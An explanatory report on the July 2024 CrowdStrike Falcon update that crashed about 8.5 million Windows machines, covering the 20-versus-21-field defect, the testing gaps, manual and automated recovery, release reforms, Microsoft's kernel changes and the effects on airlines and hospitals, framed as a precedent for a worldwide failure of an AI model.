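# The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a precedent for the global failure of a single software product

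## The outage of 19 July 2024 and the terms needed to follow it

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers against attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers running Microsoft's Windows operating system. Airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals put off procedures, trading slowed on financial markets and emergency lines went down. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, called the outage "the most catastrophic IT failure the world has ever seen". The cause was CrowdStrike's own mistake in a routine file, which its checks failed to catch, and not an attack.

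The vendors changed how they release software, and national authorities held hearings and reviews, but states did not agree on any binding international rule. That record matters for artificial intelligence because businesses and public services now rely on a small number of AI models (the trained programs behind chatbots and automated assistants), and a fault in one of them could also reach users in many countries on the same day. The question is what we can learn from one accidental, worldwide product failure about the political response to a similar failure of an AI model.

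### From release to repair

On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the Falcon sensor, the part of the product that runs on each customer's computer. The new version could detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs pass data to one another. Between 5 March and 24 April the company sent out four sets of detection rules that used this feature, and all four worked. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July it sent two more. One of them required the sensor to check a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed Windows.

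CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage. Some American accounts date the release to 18 July because it was still evening on the west coast. The faulty file could only reach Windows machines that were running version 7.11 or later of the Falcon sensor and were online during those 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines were not affected.

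Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes, but it did not fix the machines that had already crashed. The faulty file was still on their disks, and Falcon starts early each time a computer boots. Some machines stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. Others kept crashing before they could, and for these CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a manual workaround. Someone had to start the computer in safe mode, in which Windows loads little beyond the essentials, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) explained. Many organisations had thousands of such machines in different places.

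On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques that sped up the recovery. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), where the company posted its progress, reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Customers needed about ten days to recover, although CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file in 78 minutes.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the 99% figure compares the number of Windows sensors connected on 29 July with the number connected before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by this measure connections were back to normal. But the figure covers all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so it does not show what share of the crashed machines were working again. The base was at least 8.5 million, so the remaining 1% is at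 least 85,000 computers, which may have been disconnected because of ordinary variation or because they were still waiting for a technician.

### What Falcon does, and why it updates itself

Security companies use "endpoint" to mean any device on a network at which work gets done, such as a laptop, desktop computer or server. Endpoint security software runs on each device, looks for signs of an attack and tries to block it. Older antivirus products compared files with a catalogue of known malicious ones. Attackers could often get round this by altering a file slightly. Newer products also look at behaviour, such as which program started another and what files it then changed.

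Falcon is one of the newer kind. It consists of a sensor on the device and a service on CrowdStrike's own computers that collects reports from all the sensors and analyses them together. The company can reconfigure the sensors remotely in real time, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for the year to January 2024. This is a large part of what customers pay for. When CrowdStrike's analysts spot a new technique in an attack on one customer, they can write a rule to detect it and quickly send that rule to all the others, but a mistake sent through the same channel will also reach all of them.

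CrowdStrike changes Falcon in two ways. It sometimes issues a new version of the sensor, with new program code. Far more often it issues a content update, a file that changes what the installed software looks for without changing the software's code. CrowdStrike (2024) said it does this to adapt quickly to new threats, and security vendors in general also issue content updates. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told a US House subcommittee in September 2024 that the company sent out ten to twelve content updates every day (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

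Before July 2024, CrowdStrike tried each new sensor version on its own machines first, then on those of volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent content updates, including the file of 19 July, to all customers in one session, and customers could not choose when to receive them.

### Why it runs in the kernel

The faulty rule crashed whole computers because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where an error stops the entire machine. In an ordinary program, the same rule would have closed only that program. Doan and Day reported that Ann Johnson, a security executive at Microsoft, compared the update to bad fuel in a car, which runs through the entire engine and so affects the whole vehicle.

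Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security vendors accept this risk. A product running in the kernel can monitor activity across the whole system, such as every new process and every change to a file. It can start early enough in the boot sequence to precede malicious software that loads before ordinary programs. It is also harder to disable, which intruders who gain administrator rights often try to do. It may also run faster for some tasks, such as inspecting heavy network traffic. However, it is less resilient, because kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can.

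There is disagreement about how much of a security product has to run in the kernel. At the hearing, Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, told Meyers that some of CrowdStrike's competitors called kernel access dangerous and thought it better to send updates to the part of the system where ordinary programs run. Meyers answered that securing an operating system without kernel access would be very difficult. Microsoft said vendors could already strike a better balance. Silicon Republic reported in the week after the outage that Microsoft also said it let outside security companies into the Windows kernel because of a 2009 agreement with the European Union, which it had made to avoid a competition investigation. If that is right, the design that made the crash possible was partly a result of regulation.

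### Under one per cent of Windows machines

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash, estimates that 8.5 million Windows machines were affected, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft received fewer crash reports than that, but their number cannot be used to check the estimate because Microsoft samples the reports and receives them only from customers who choose to send them.

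More than 99 in every 100 Windows computers kept working, but the disruption was still worldwide. Microsoft explained that CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Home users rarely have Falcon, but many large organisations do. Meyers told the subcommittee that, as of 30 April 2024, customers included 298 companies in the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest American companies by revenue), 538 in the Fortune 1000, and 43 of the 50 US states. Falcon runs on shop tills and cash machines as well as office computers. A crashed computer at a check-in desk delays everyone in the queue, while a crashed office laptop stops one person from working.

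Not every CrowdStrike customer was affected, though. Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage affected about a quarter of the Fortune 500, well under half of the 298 that were CrowdStrike customers. Some of the gap may exist because a number of companies install Falcon only in selected business units.

Swalwell also told the hearing that CrowdStrike had ranked first in endpoint security the year before, with 17.7% of the market. That figure, from the research firm IDC, is older than he suggested. It covers July 2021 to June 2022, when CrowdStrike narrowly led Microsoft, which had 16.4%, according to CrowdStrike's *IDC Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Share Report, July 2021-June 2022*. The market was then worth $8.6 billion a year; IDC's *Endpoint Security Market Shares 2022* (2023) put it at $6.8 billion twelve months earlier. CrowdStrike had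 lost the lead by the time of the outage. Microsoft (2024) announced that IDC had ranked it first for 2023, with 25.8%. Gartner, another research firm, estimated 2023 revenue shares of 14.74% for CrowdStrike and 40.16% for Microsoft, as Silicon Republic reported. The gap between the two Microsoft figures suggests that IDC and Gartner define the market differently.

By either firm's figures, CrowdStrike sold less than a fifth of the world's endpoint security, and it was probably the second-largest vendor in July 2024. A regulator would have had little reason to single the company out for its market share alone, but ample reason to do so because of who its customers were. Gartner estimates that the two leading vendors together hold about 40% of the market, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market. Who are they?* (2026).

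### Terms

A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. Scientific American's *Massive CrowdStrike Tech Outage Highlights Global Vulnerabilities* (2024), an essay by a security researcher, applies the idea to software suppliers with direct, trusted access to their customers' computers. Falcon was a single point of failure for each computer that ran it, but not for the world's computers as a whole. It could also be one for an airline, even an airline with spare machines, if the spares ran the same software and received the same file.

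Two terms describe ways of limiting the harm from a bad update. A *staged rollout* means releasing an update to a small group first and widening the release only if that group has no problems. Engineers often call the groups "rings", and Microsoft later used the word when it required security vendors to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. A *rollback* means returning a product to its last working version. CrowdStrike rolled back the faulty file on 19 July, but this could help only machines able to stay online and download the replacement.

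A *hosted model* is an AI model that runs on its provider's or a cloud company's servers and that customers reach over the internet. Unlike Falcon, it is not installed on customers' machines, so the provider can restore an earlier version on its servers without sending anyone to repair computers by hand. However, if every customer uses the same version, a fault in it can reach them all.

*Unavailability* is a failure in which the product stops responding, as the crashed Windows machines did. A *behaviour failure* is one in which an AI model keeps responding but its answers or actions are wrong. People at airports on 19 July could see that the screens were down, but a behaviour failure can take longer to notice because a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

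The remaining terms concern governments. A *critical third party* is an outside supplier that regulators supervise because many regulated firms, such as banks, depend on it. A *binding international rule* is an obligation that states accept under international law, such as a treaty duty. *Non-binding guidance* covers the joint advice, principles and declarations that states or their agencies issue without legal obligation. For example, if several states promised in a treaty to make security vendors stage their updates, a state that did nothing would breach international law. If their cybersecurity agencies instead published joint advice to stage updates, a government or a vendor could ignore it without breaching any international obligation. National law can bind the companies in a country, sometimes very strictly, without creating any duty for other states.

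## The defect in the update and why testing missed it

The error that crashed Windows on 19 July had been in the Falcon sensor since February. It did no harm for almost five months because no detection rule used the part of the program that contained it. Most of what outsiders know about the error comes from the root cause analysis that CrowdStrike published on 6 August 2024.

### A list of 20 values and a rule for the 21st

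The new detection feature in version 7.11 of the sensor was a template for rules about named pipes, one kind of channel between Windows programs. A template sets out the fields that a rule can test. When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies the sensor. The sensor collects details about the event in a numbered list, and a component called the content interpreter compares the list with the current rules. Each rule has a condition for every field, which can be specific, such as a particular piece of text, or a wildcard, which accepts anything.

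CrowdStrike's developers described the template in two places. The definitions file listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied values for only 20 of them. The company's analysts write rules in an interface based on the definitions file, so they had no reason to think that the value for field 21 would be missing.

Here is a simplified example. The contents are invented, but the number of fields and the two kinds of condition match the real case.

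| Field | Value supplied by the sensor | Condition in an earlier rule | Condition in the rule of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pipe-A" | "pipe-A" | "pipe-A" |
| 2 to 20 | 19 other details | Anything | Anything |
| 21 | None | Anything | "B" |

The earlier rule accepted any value in field 21, so the interpreter did not need to look at it. The rule of 19 July required the interpreter to fetch the 21st value and compare it with "B". The list ended at the 20th value, but the interpreter's code did not check for the end of the list, so it read whatever came next in the computer's memory. This mistake, called an out-of-bounds read, ranked sixth in a 2024 list of the most common software weaknesses (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025, *Software is Infrastructure*).

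CrowdStrike published the record of one such crash. Each position in the list holds the memory address of a piece of text. The record shows 20 valid addresses followed by a number that is not a valid address. The interpreter checked whether that number was zero, which would have meant an empty position. It was not zero, so the interpreter tried to read from that address. There was no memory there, and Windows crashed.

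According to the full analysis, the sensor supplied too little data. The rule of 19 July was valid under CrowdStrike's own definitions, and it exposed a mistake in the program already installed on customers' machines. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) could suggest instead that the file contained too much data, because it states that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21.

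### Why every check passed

CrowdStrike's tools did not compare the two numbers when they compiled the sensor's source code into a working program. The developers then tested the template both by hand and automatically. The automated tests used 12 cases that CrowdStrike had chosen to represent normal use, and covered all supported versions of Windows. They were meant to show that the right data passed through the template and produced the right alerts. But the developers had chosen the contents of the test rules by hand, and every rule had a wildcard in field 21.

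SecurityWeek pointed out that Microsoft's hardware laboratory had also evaluated and signed the driver, the part of Falcon that runs in the kernel. That evaluation used the rule files available at the time, none of which had a specific condition in field 21.

On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test to see how the new template affected the computer's performance and how many detections it produced. The test rule accepted any value so that it would match as often as possible, which is a reasonable way to create a heavy load but cannot reveal that a value is missing. The four sets of rules that CrowdStrike released that spring also had wildcards in field 21, so their success showed only that those particular rules worked. Tokar (2026), in *The 21st Field*, distinguishes passing a test from verifying a contract: the tests used real workloads, but they could all succeed while the two parts of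 the program disagreed about the number of inputs.

The last check before release was the content validator, a program that CrowdStrike runs on its own systems to examine each new file. The validator compared the new rules with the definitions file, which listed 21 fields, so it approved a rule that used the 21st.

According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), the sensor also verifies that each file it receives comes from the company's servers and that nobody has altered it. These checks protect customers from attackers, but they could not catch the defect on 19 July because the file was the one CrowdStrike had meant to send.

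According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company released the July rules because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier releases. None of these involved running the new rule in the interpreter. ERNW's *CrowdStrike* (2024), an analysis by a security company that reviews software for clients including the German government, hypothesizes that CrowdStrike never tried the file on an ordinary Windows computer, where the crash would have appeared almost at once. The hypothesis fits CrowdStrike's repairs, which included a new requirement to test every rule before release.

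### The repairs

CrowdStrike had finished some of the repairs when it published its analysis on 6 August and gave target dates for the others.

| Defect | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler did not compare the number of declared inputs with the number supplied | The compiler now checks the number | Written 19 July, in use from 27 July |
| The interpreter could read past the end of the list | The interpreter now checks the length of the list first | Added 25 July, due for general release by 9 August |
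| The sensor supplied 20 inputs instead of 21 | The sensor now supplies 21 | Due for general release by 9 August |
| All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21 | Automated tests now try a specific condition in every field of every template | Complete by 6 August |
| The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs | The validator now allows only a wildcard in field 21 | Complete by 6 August |
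| The validator did not check rules against the inputs actually supplied | The validator will reject rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new rule in the interpreter | New procedures require a test of every rule | Complete by 6 August |

CrowdStrike also released the two sensor fixes for older sensor versions, back to 7.11. It used the new compiler check to look for the same mistake in its other templates and did not find it on any operating system.

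Almost any of these repairs would have prevented the outage if CrowdStrike had made it earlier. The compiler check would have exposed the mistake before version 7.11 reached customers. A test with a specific condition in field 21 would have crashed a test machine. If the interpreter had checked the length of the list, Windows would have kept running, even if the new rule did not work.

Two of the repairs have different purposes, although ERNW thought they conflicted. The new tests use specific conditions in every field to examine the sensor's code. The validator forbids a specific condition in field 21, a restriction that protected customers whose sensors still supplied only 20 inputs.

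ERNW's main criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the repairs focus too much on the 21st field. ERNW argues that the more serious problem is that Falcon interprets detection rules in the kernel at all, because a different mistake in a future rule could crash Windows again.

### Why Windows stopped, and stopped again

Windows stops the whole machine after a kernel error because the core of the system may no longer be intact. Continuing to run could damage files or erase data, so ERNW calls the blue error screen the lesser of two evils.

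ERNW explains that security products usually divide the work to limit this risk. A driver in the kernel collects information and blocks threats, while an ordinary program outside the kernel evaluates the rules, so a bad rule can crash only that program. Falcon's driver evaluated the rules itself. ERNW wants CrowdStrike to move the whole interpreter out of the kernel, although it accepts that this would take time and might make the product slower or less able to catch some threats.

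As a lesser measure, ERNW suggests wrapping the interpreter in an exception handler, code that runs when an error occurs. This probably would not have worked. Microsoft's *Bug Check 0x50*, the documentation for this type of crash, states that such a handler cannot protect against it and that the program has to check the address beforehand. According to its preliminary review, CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with problematic content, but the interpreter could not handle this exception.

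Restarting the computer often led to another crash because the faulty file was still on the disk. Windows gives each driver a start type that determines when it loads. Microsoft's published crash data shows that Falcon's main driver had start type 1. Microsoft's *What determines when a driver is loaded* explains that drivers of this type start while the operating system is still initialising. A second Falcon driver had type 0, which loads even earlier. On 19 July the sensor was therefore already running when Windows and its services began to create named pipes. The next notification about a pipe made the interpreter apply the faulty rule again, and the computer crashed before anyone could use it normally.

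Some machines escaped the crash loop because they had time to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) therefore told customers to try a restart before the manual repair, and to use a network cable if possible because a wired connection comes up much faster than Wi-Fi. *One Year Later* (2025) reported that CrowdStrike had since added a function that detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the computer into safe mode.

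### How much of the account outsiders can confirm

There is good evidence for the immediate cause of the crashes. Microsoft examined crash reports from affected computers and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had made an out-of-bounds read. It also found signs that the driver had read the rule file. Microsoft did not work out how the file led to the bad read, which would have needed more debugging. It published its steps, so anyone with a crash record can repeat the analysis.

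The history of the testing is harder to check because the details of the 12 cases, the stress test and the validator come from CrowdStrike. ERNW and Bernardi and colleagues criticise the company's practices but rely on its report for these facts, so they do not independently confirm them.

The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 disputed part of the account, alleging that attackers could exploit the bug, according to The Stack's *CrowdStrike RCA leaves a lacuna firm rebuts vulnerability claims*. CrowdStrike replied that the interpreter only compares the value it reads with a pattern, and that an attacker could not use it to change memory or take control of the program. It added that two outside security companies, both hired by CrowdStrike, had examined the claims. Its anniversary report mentions continuing outside reviews of its code but does not give their findings. The dispute does not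 affect the explanation of the crash, since both sides accept that there was a bug.

CrowdStrike's report also barely explains why the company worked this way. Surfing Complexity's *CrowdStrike* (2024), a post by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, lists questions the report leaves open, including whether a content update had ever crashed customers' machines before, whether customers had asked for gradual releases, and, if so, what priority the company gave the request. The answers would help show whether CrowdStrike overlooked the risk or knew about it and put other work first.

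### Checks that share a wrong assumption

Extra checks add little protection if they depend on the same wrong assumption. The interface for writing rules and the validator both relied on the definitions file, so the validator could not detect a mistake in that file. The automated tests, the stress test and the spring releases all had a wildcard in field 21, so they gave CrowdStrike no protection against a rule that used that field.

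Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar failure in structural engineering. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, sank during a test, and the loss cost about $700 million. The engineers' computer model divided the structure into small pieces. In one critical part the pieces were too large, so the model underestimated the forces on the walls there by 45%. A separate team had checked the results with different software, but its model was also too coarse to show the problem.

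Releasing software gradually does not remove this risk either. In June 2025 Google's cloud services failed in many places after a policy update triggered a fault in recently released code. Google had released that code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part could not run until someone made a particular kind of policy change. Version 7.11 of Falcon had also gone through a staged rollout, and the missing input caused no problems until a rule used it.

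In both cases, new data made existing code do something it had not done before. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) uses the outage to argue that data matters as much as code in real systems but that developers validate it less often. The July file contained no program code, as CrowdStrike correctly said, but it still determined what code in the kernel would do.

Two of CrowdStrike's repairs address this directly. The compiler now compares the definitions file with the sensor's code, and new rules must run in the interpreter before release. But Hochstein warns in *The “CrowdStrike” approach to reliability work* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) that concentrating on the causes of past incidents can hide other risks, because there is no reason to expect the next failure to have the same cause as the last.

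## Release to every customer at once, repair by hand, and what the vendors changed

A staged rollout can limit the harm from a bad update even if nobody foresaw the fault. In July 2024 CrowdStrike used staged rollouts for new versions of the Falcon sensor, but not for content updates.

### Why code and content travelled differently

Adam Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike treated content updates as configuration information, not as code. Once a content file passed the validator, CrowdStrike sent it straight to all customers.

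Customers who stayed one or two sensor versions behind could still receive the faulty file, because the oldest affected version, 7.11, was almost five months old. Government agencies received the same file on the same schedule as commercial customers.

The company had some reason to trust this process. Ten to twelve updates a day is about 4,000 a year, and Meyers said CrowdStrike had kept up that pace since it began sending such files. He said the validator had been in use for more than a decade and that, to his knowledge, this particular problem had never occurred before. That leaves open whether other content updates had crashed customers' machines. But even a very low failure rate is dangerous if every failure reaches all customers.

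### The case for speed

CrowdStrike justifies fast release by arguing that attackers also move fast. Meyers wrote in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) that a defender has to observe a threat, decide what to do and act before the attacker does. He compared the protection customers gain from one another to immunity in a community. If CrowdStrike discovers a new technique at noon and holds back the new rule from most customers for six hours, an attacker who knows the technique can use it against them that afternoon.

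Customers still have some protection while an update is delayed, because the sensor keeps its existing rules and the detection models built into its code. Some updates are also less urgent than others. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the July file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The review does not mention an attack in progress that required the file that morning, and the company had not released a rule of this type for almost three months. Holding the file back for a few hours of testing would probably have added little risk.

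Almost two dozen former employees said in a Semafor article that CrowdStrike put speed before quality. Mark Green, the committee's chairman, asked the company about the article in writing. CrowdStrike denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage. Green also asked how many complaints about quality control it had received from employees in the past year, and it did not give a number.

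### What a first ring would have changed

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes and crashed about 8.5 million machines, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. As an illustration, if CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of its customers' machines and checked them before releasing it to the rest, about 85,000 machines would have crashed.

| Size of the first ring | Machines that crash | Time to crash as many at the even rate |
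|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,500 | 5 seconds |
| 1% | 85,000 | 47 seconds |
| 10% | 850,000 | 8 minutes |
| Everyone, as on 19 July | 8.5 million | 78 minutes |

The real rate must have varied, but no company could have noticed the crashes, found the cause and withdrawn the file in 47 seconds. Releasing in rings, to one group of customers at a time, limits the damage because the vendor does not have to react that quickly.

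The limit depends on the machines in the ring resembling the others and on the vendor waiting long enough for problems to appear. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a rule that slows computers down or raises false alarms may take longer to notice.

Green told Meyers that a staged release would have prevented the outage. That would be true if CrowdStrike's own computers had received the file first, because they would have crashed before any customer received it. Otherwise, by this calculation, a staged release would only have made the outage much smaller.

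### Repair by hand

For computers that kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave these instructions:

1. Connect the computer to the network by cable and restart it, in case it can download the corrected file in time.
2. If it crashes again, start it in safe mode or in the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs.
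3. Open CrowdStrike's folder among the Windows drivers and delete the file whose name begins with C-00000291, but nothing else.
4. Shut the computer down completely and start it again.

The steps were simple, but someone had to carry them out on each machine. Mike Ezell, a congressman from Mississippi, told the hearing that in rural areas, getting the right technician to the site could have taken days. Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

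Servers rented from cloud companies needed a different procedure because they are virtual machines, which a technician cannot work on in person. An administrator could detach the server's virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and return the disk. The administrator could also restore a copy of the disk saved before 04:09 UTC, but this would usually lose any data written after that copy was saved.

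Disk encryption slowed the repairs. Many organisations use BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts a computer's disk so that a thief cannot read it. Before deleting the file from an encrypted computer, a technician might have to enter a recovery key unique to that computer. CrowdStrike linked to instructions for finding the keys in several management systems. If an organisation kept its keys on a Windows server that had also crashed, it would have had to repair that server first.

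On 21 July Microsoft and CrowdStrike released a tool for making a USB drive that started the computer and removed the file automatically. It saved technicians from typing commands, but they still had to visit each machine. They also needed a recovery key for every encrypted device, according to CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024).

On 22 July, CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair that could work without a technician visiting the computer. MCNC (2024), a non-profit network operator in North Carolina, explained it to its members. Once a customer opted in, CrowdStrike tried to update the Falcon sensor's detection logic so that the sensor would quarantine the faulty file, as it would malware, before the file could crash the computer. The update had to arrive before the next crash, so MCNC recommended a wired connection and warned that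 the process could take up to five restarts. If it failed, a technician had to repair the computer by hand.

On 23 July CrowdStrike added the file to its list of known malicious files for customers on its main American and European systems, according to its remediation hub. Customers on its separate government systems had to ask for this.

Meyers told the hearing that the automated method took "the next day or so" to arrive, and that most of the recovery happened after that. His written testimony says it arrived on Monday 22 July, three days after the crash, so customers spent the first weekend repairing machines by hand or with USB drives. CrowdStrike was also warning them about a fake recovery manual and fake Falcon updates that installed malicious software.

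### CrowdStrike's new release process

CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages too. According to its root cause analysis, a new rule goes first to a small trial group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups. After each step the company waits and collects data on the effects, then either widens the release or rolls the rule back. Meyers said that the process now begins with tests on CrowdStrike's own computers, and that a fault like the July one would show up there.

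Customers can choose whether each group of their machines receives content updates as early as possible, at general release, later still or not at all. A hospital could, for example, put a few test computers in the early group and its most important servers in the last one. Those servers would go without the newest detection rules for a while, a drawback that Meyers acknowledged. Troy Carter, a congressman from Louisiana, asked whether CrowdStrike could override a customer's choice if a threat was serious enough, and Meyers said it could not.

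By 1 August, 13 days after the outage, CrowdStrike was sending content updates under enhanced procedures, according to *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit organisation. The speed of this change suggests that no major technical obstacle had stood in the way. CrowdStrike already released code in rings, and Eric Swalwell told the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had begun releasing updates gradually after a similar failure in 2007. In CrowdStrike's defence, Meyers said he did not believe it was standard in the industry to treat content as code.

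Outsiders can check only part of CrowdStrike's new release process. Customers can see the new settings and compare when a file arrives on different groups of their machines, but they cannot see how carefully CrowdStrike tests a rule internally. The root cause analysis does not give the size of the deployment rings or how long CrowdStrike waits between them. Meyers described the process to Congress under oath, so his account carries more weight than a press release, but the committee did not inspect the process.

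CrowdStrike's outside reviews also cover the whole process from development to release. The company did not name the reviewers in its analysis or testimony. Without the reviewers' names or findings, the public knows only that CrowdStrike asked for criticism.

### Microsoft's changes to Windows

In September 2024 Microsoft invited CrowdStrike and other security vendors to a summit on making their products more reliable. They discussed safer ways to release updates and what Windows would need to provide for security products to do more of their work outside the kernel. In November Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme of changes to Windows and to its rules for vendors. According to *Microsoft Boosts Device Security With Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Schwartz, 2024), the outage was a major reason for the programme.

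Eric Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive that Microsoft said it would require vendors to deploy all updates to security products gradually. A news summary by AllMind dates Microsoft's stricter rules for security vendors to 1 April 2025. This extends CrowdStrike's reform to its competitors, but Microsoft runs the programme privately, so the public cannot easily tell whether vendors comply.

Another change, Quick Machine Recovery, is meant to replace the technician's visit. It lets administrators send a repair to a computer that cannot start normally, according to TechYes (2024). It uses the Windows Recovery Environment, which technicians had to open by hand in July 2024. Microsoft released the feature in August 2025, according to AllMind. Someone must still find the fault and prepare a repair, and the broken computer must be able to get online. Administrators can try the feature on a test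 machine, but that cannot show how well it would work on millions of computers at once.

The most ambitious change is to let security products run outside the kernel, in user mode, where ordinary programs run. Microsoft announced this in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Petri's *Windows 11 25H2* reported that Microsoft would start a private preview of the Windows endpoint security platform in July 2025 and aimed to have it ready for that year's main Windows release. Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, about a year later than it had aimed.

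Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains how the platform works. Windows itself monitors activity such as new processes and changes to files or system settings. It notifies the security product, which runs in user mode and can have Windows block the activity. If the product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system. With this design, a mistake like the one in July 2024 should crash the security product but not the computer.

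Few customers have this protection yet, because vendors have to adapt their products first. Bitdefender planned to support the platform in its free antivirus product, and Sophos in its endpoint product, before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike gave a target of the first quarter of 2027 for Falcon, ESET gave February 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI gave the first half of that year. Microsoft listed its own product, Defender, as a preview for the first quarter of 2027.

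Falcon will probably still run partly in the kernel after that. Alex Ionescu, a senior CrowdStrike executive, said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. The safety gain therefore depends on whether CrowdStrike moves the rule interpreter out of the kernel, as ERNW recommended.

Elastic, which sells a competing security product, examined the platform with a tool for inspecting the kernel. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform* reports that the platform cannot yet do some things. The platform also has its own kernel driver, which Microsoft maintains. Vendors that rely on the platform will need less kernel code of their own, but they will all depend on Microsoft's, so a serious fault there could affect several security products at once.

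### The dispute over who may use the kernel

Microsoft attributed outside vendors' kernel access to its 2009 agreement with the European Commission, but Meyers told Congress that Microsoft had chosen an open kernel so that Windows could support many kinds of hardware. Both explanations could be true, since Microsoft may have opened the kernel for commercial reasons and later found that the agreement made it harder to close.

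Microsoft sells security software too, so competitors have reason to worry that it could give Defender an advantage by keeping kernel access for it and denying that access to everyone else. In September 2024 TechYes reported that Microsoft was under pressure from partners and regulators over plans to move vendors out of the kernel. A critic quoted in BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* called the initiative strategic positioning. He argued that CrowdStrike was an outlier and that most vendors did not have the problem Microsoft claimed to be solving.

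Falcon was unusual in interpreting its rules inside the kernel, but kernel drivers are common in security products. Sophos, for example, explained after the summit why it uses them.

The agreement need not prevent Microsoft from making Windows safer. If it requires equal access for competitors rather than kernel access specifically, Microsoft could comply by moving Defender to the new platform on the same terms as everyone else. Microsoft plans to put Defender there, but so far it has not closed the kernel to other vendors, and using the platform is voluntary.

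### What was in use in December 2026

| Change | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike releases content in stages | In use since August 2024 | CrowdStrike's reports and sworn testimony; customers can check arrival times on their own machines |
| Customers choose when to receive content | In use since August 2024 | Customers can check the settings |
| Outside reviews of Falcon | Begun by August 2024 | CrowdStrike's word |
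| Other security vendors release updates gradually | Required by Microsoft, reportedly since April 2025 | Press reports of the rule, but not of compliance |
| Remote repair of computers that cannot start | Reportedly released in August 2025 | Administrators can test it on a small scale |
| Windows platform for security products outside the kernel | Available since 17 November 2026 | Microsoft's announcement and Elastic's examination |
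| Falcon's use of that platform | Planned for early 2027 | CrowdStrike's announced date |

It is easier to confirm that a feature exists than that a company uses it carefully. Proper testing and a long enough wait before widening the release would have helped most on 19 July.

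## Who was harmed, what it cost and who paid

Most of the people harmed by the outage on 19 July, such as passengers and patients, had no contract with CrowdStrike. How badly they were affected depended on what the crashed computers were used for, how quickly technicians could repair them and whether staff could work without them.

### How crashed computers stopped services

An airline needs several computer systems working at once before a plane can leave, so a failure in one could delay a flight. According to a court order published by Courthouse News (2026), passengers alleged that the outage hit the systems airlines use to calculate an aircraft's weight, check in customers and run call-centre phones. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reported that United Airlines also could not process payments at airports.

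The outage hit airports from Singapore to Zurich, according to *Major Microsoft and Crowdstrike disruptions ground planes, banks, McDonald’s stores* (Thomson, Ghosh and Savov, 2024). CrowdStrike released the file just after noon in Singapore, 6 a.m. in Zurich and midnight in New York. The working day had begun in Asia, so offices there were probably more exposed than American offices that had closed for the night. Airports, hospitals and data centres run around the clock, so they were exposed whatever the local time.

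Not every affected organisation stopped work. The New York subway lost its arrival information on most lines, but the trains kept running. McDonald's and the London Stock Exchange Group reported problems, while Bloomberg's terminals, which many traders use, worked normally. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) adds that the outage disrupted large banks and federal government systems in the United States and that some factories and ports shut briefly.

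Some early reports probably blamed CrowdStrike for problems it didn't cause. Microsoft's Azure cloud service and 365 office software had a separate failure at about the same time, and Thomson and colleagues reported that this failure caused the first problems in the United States.

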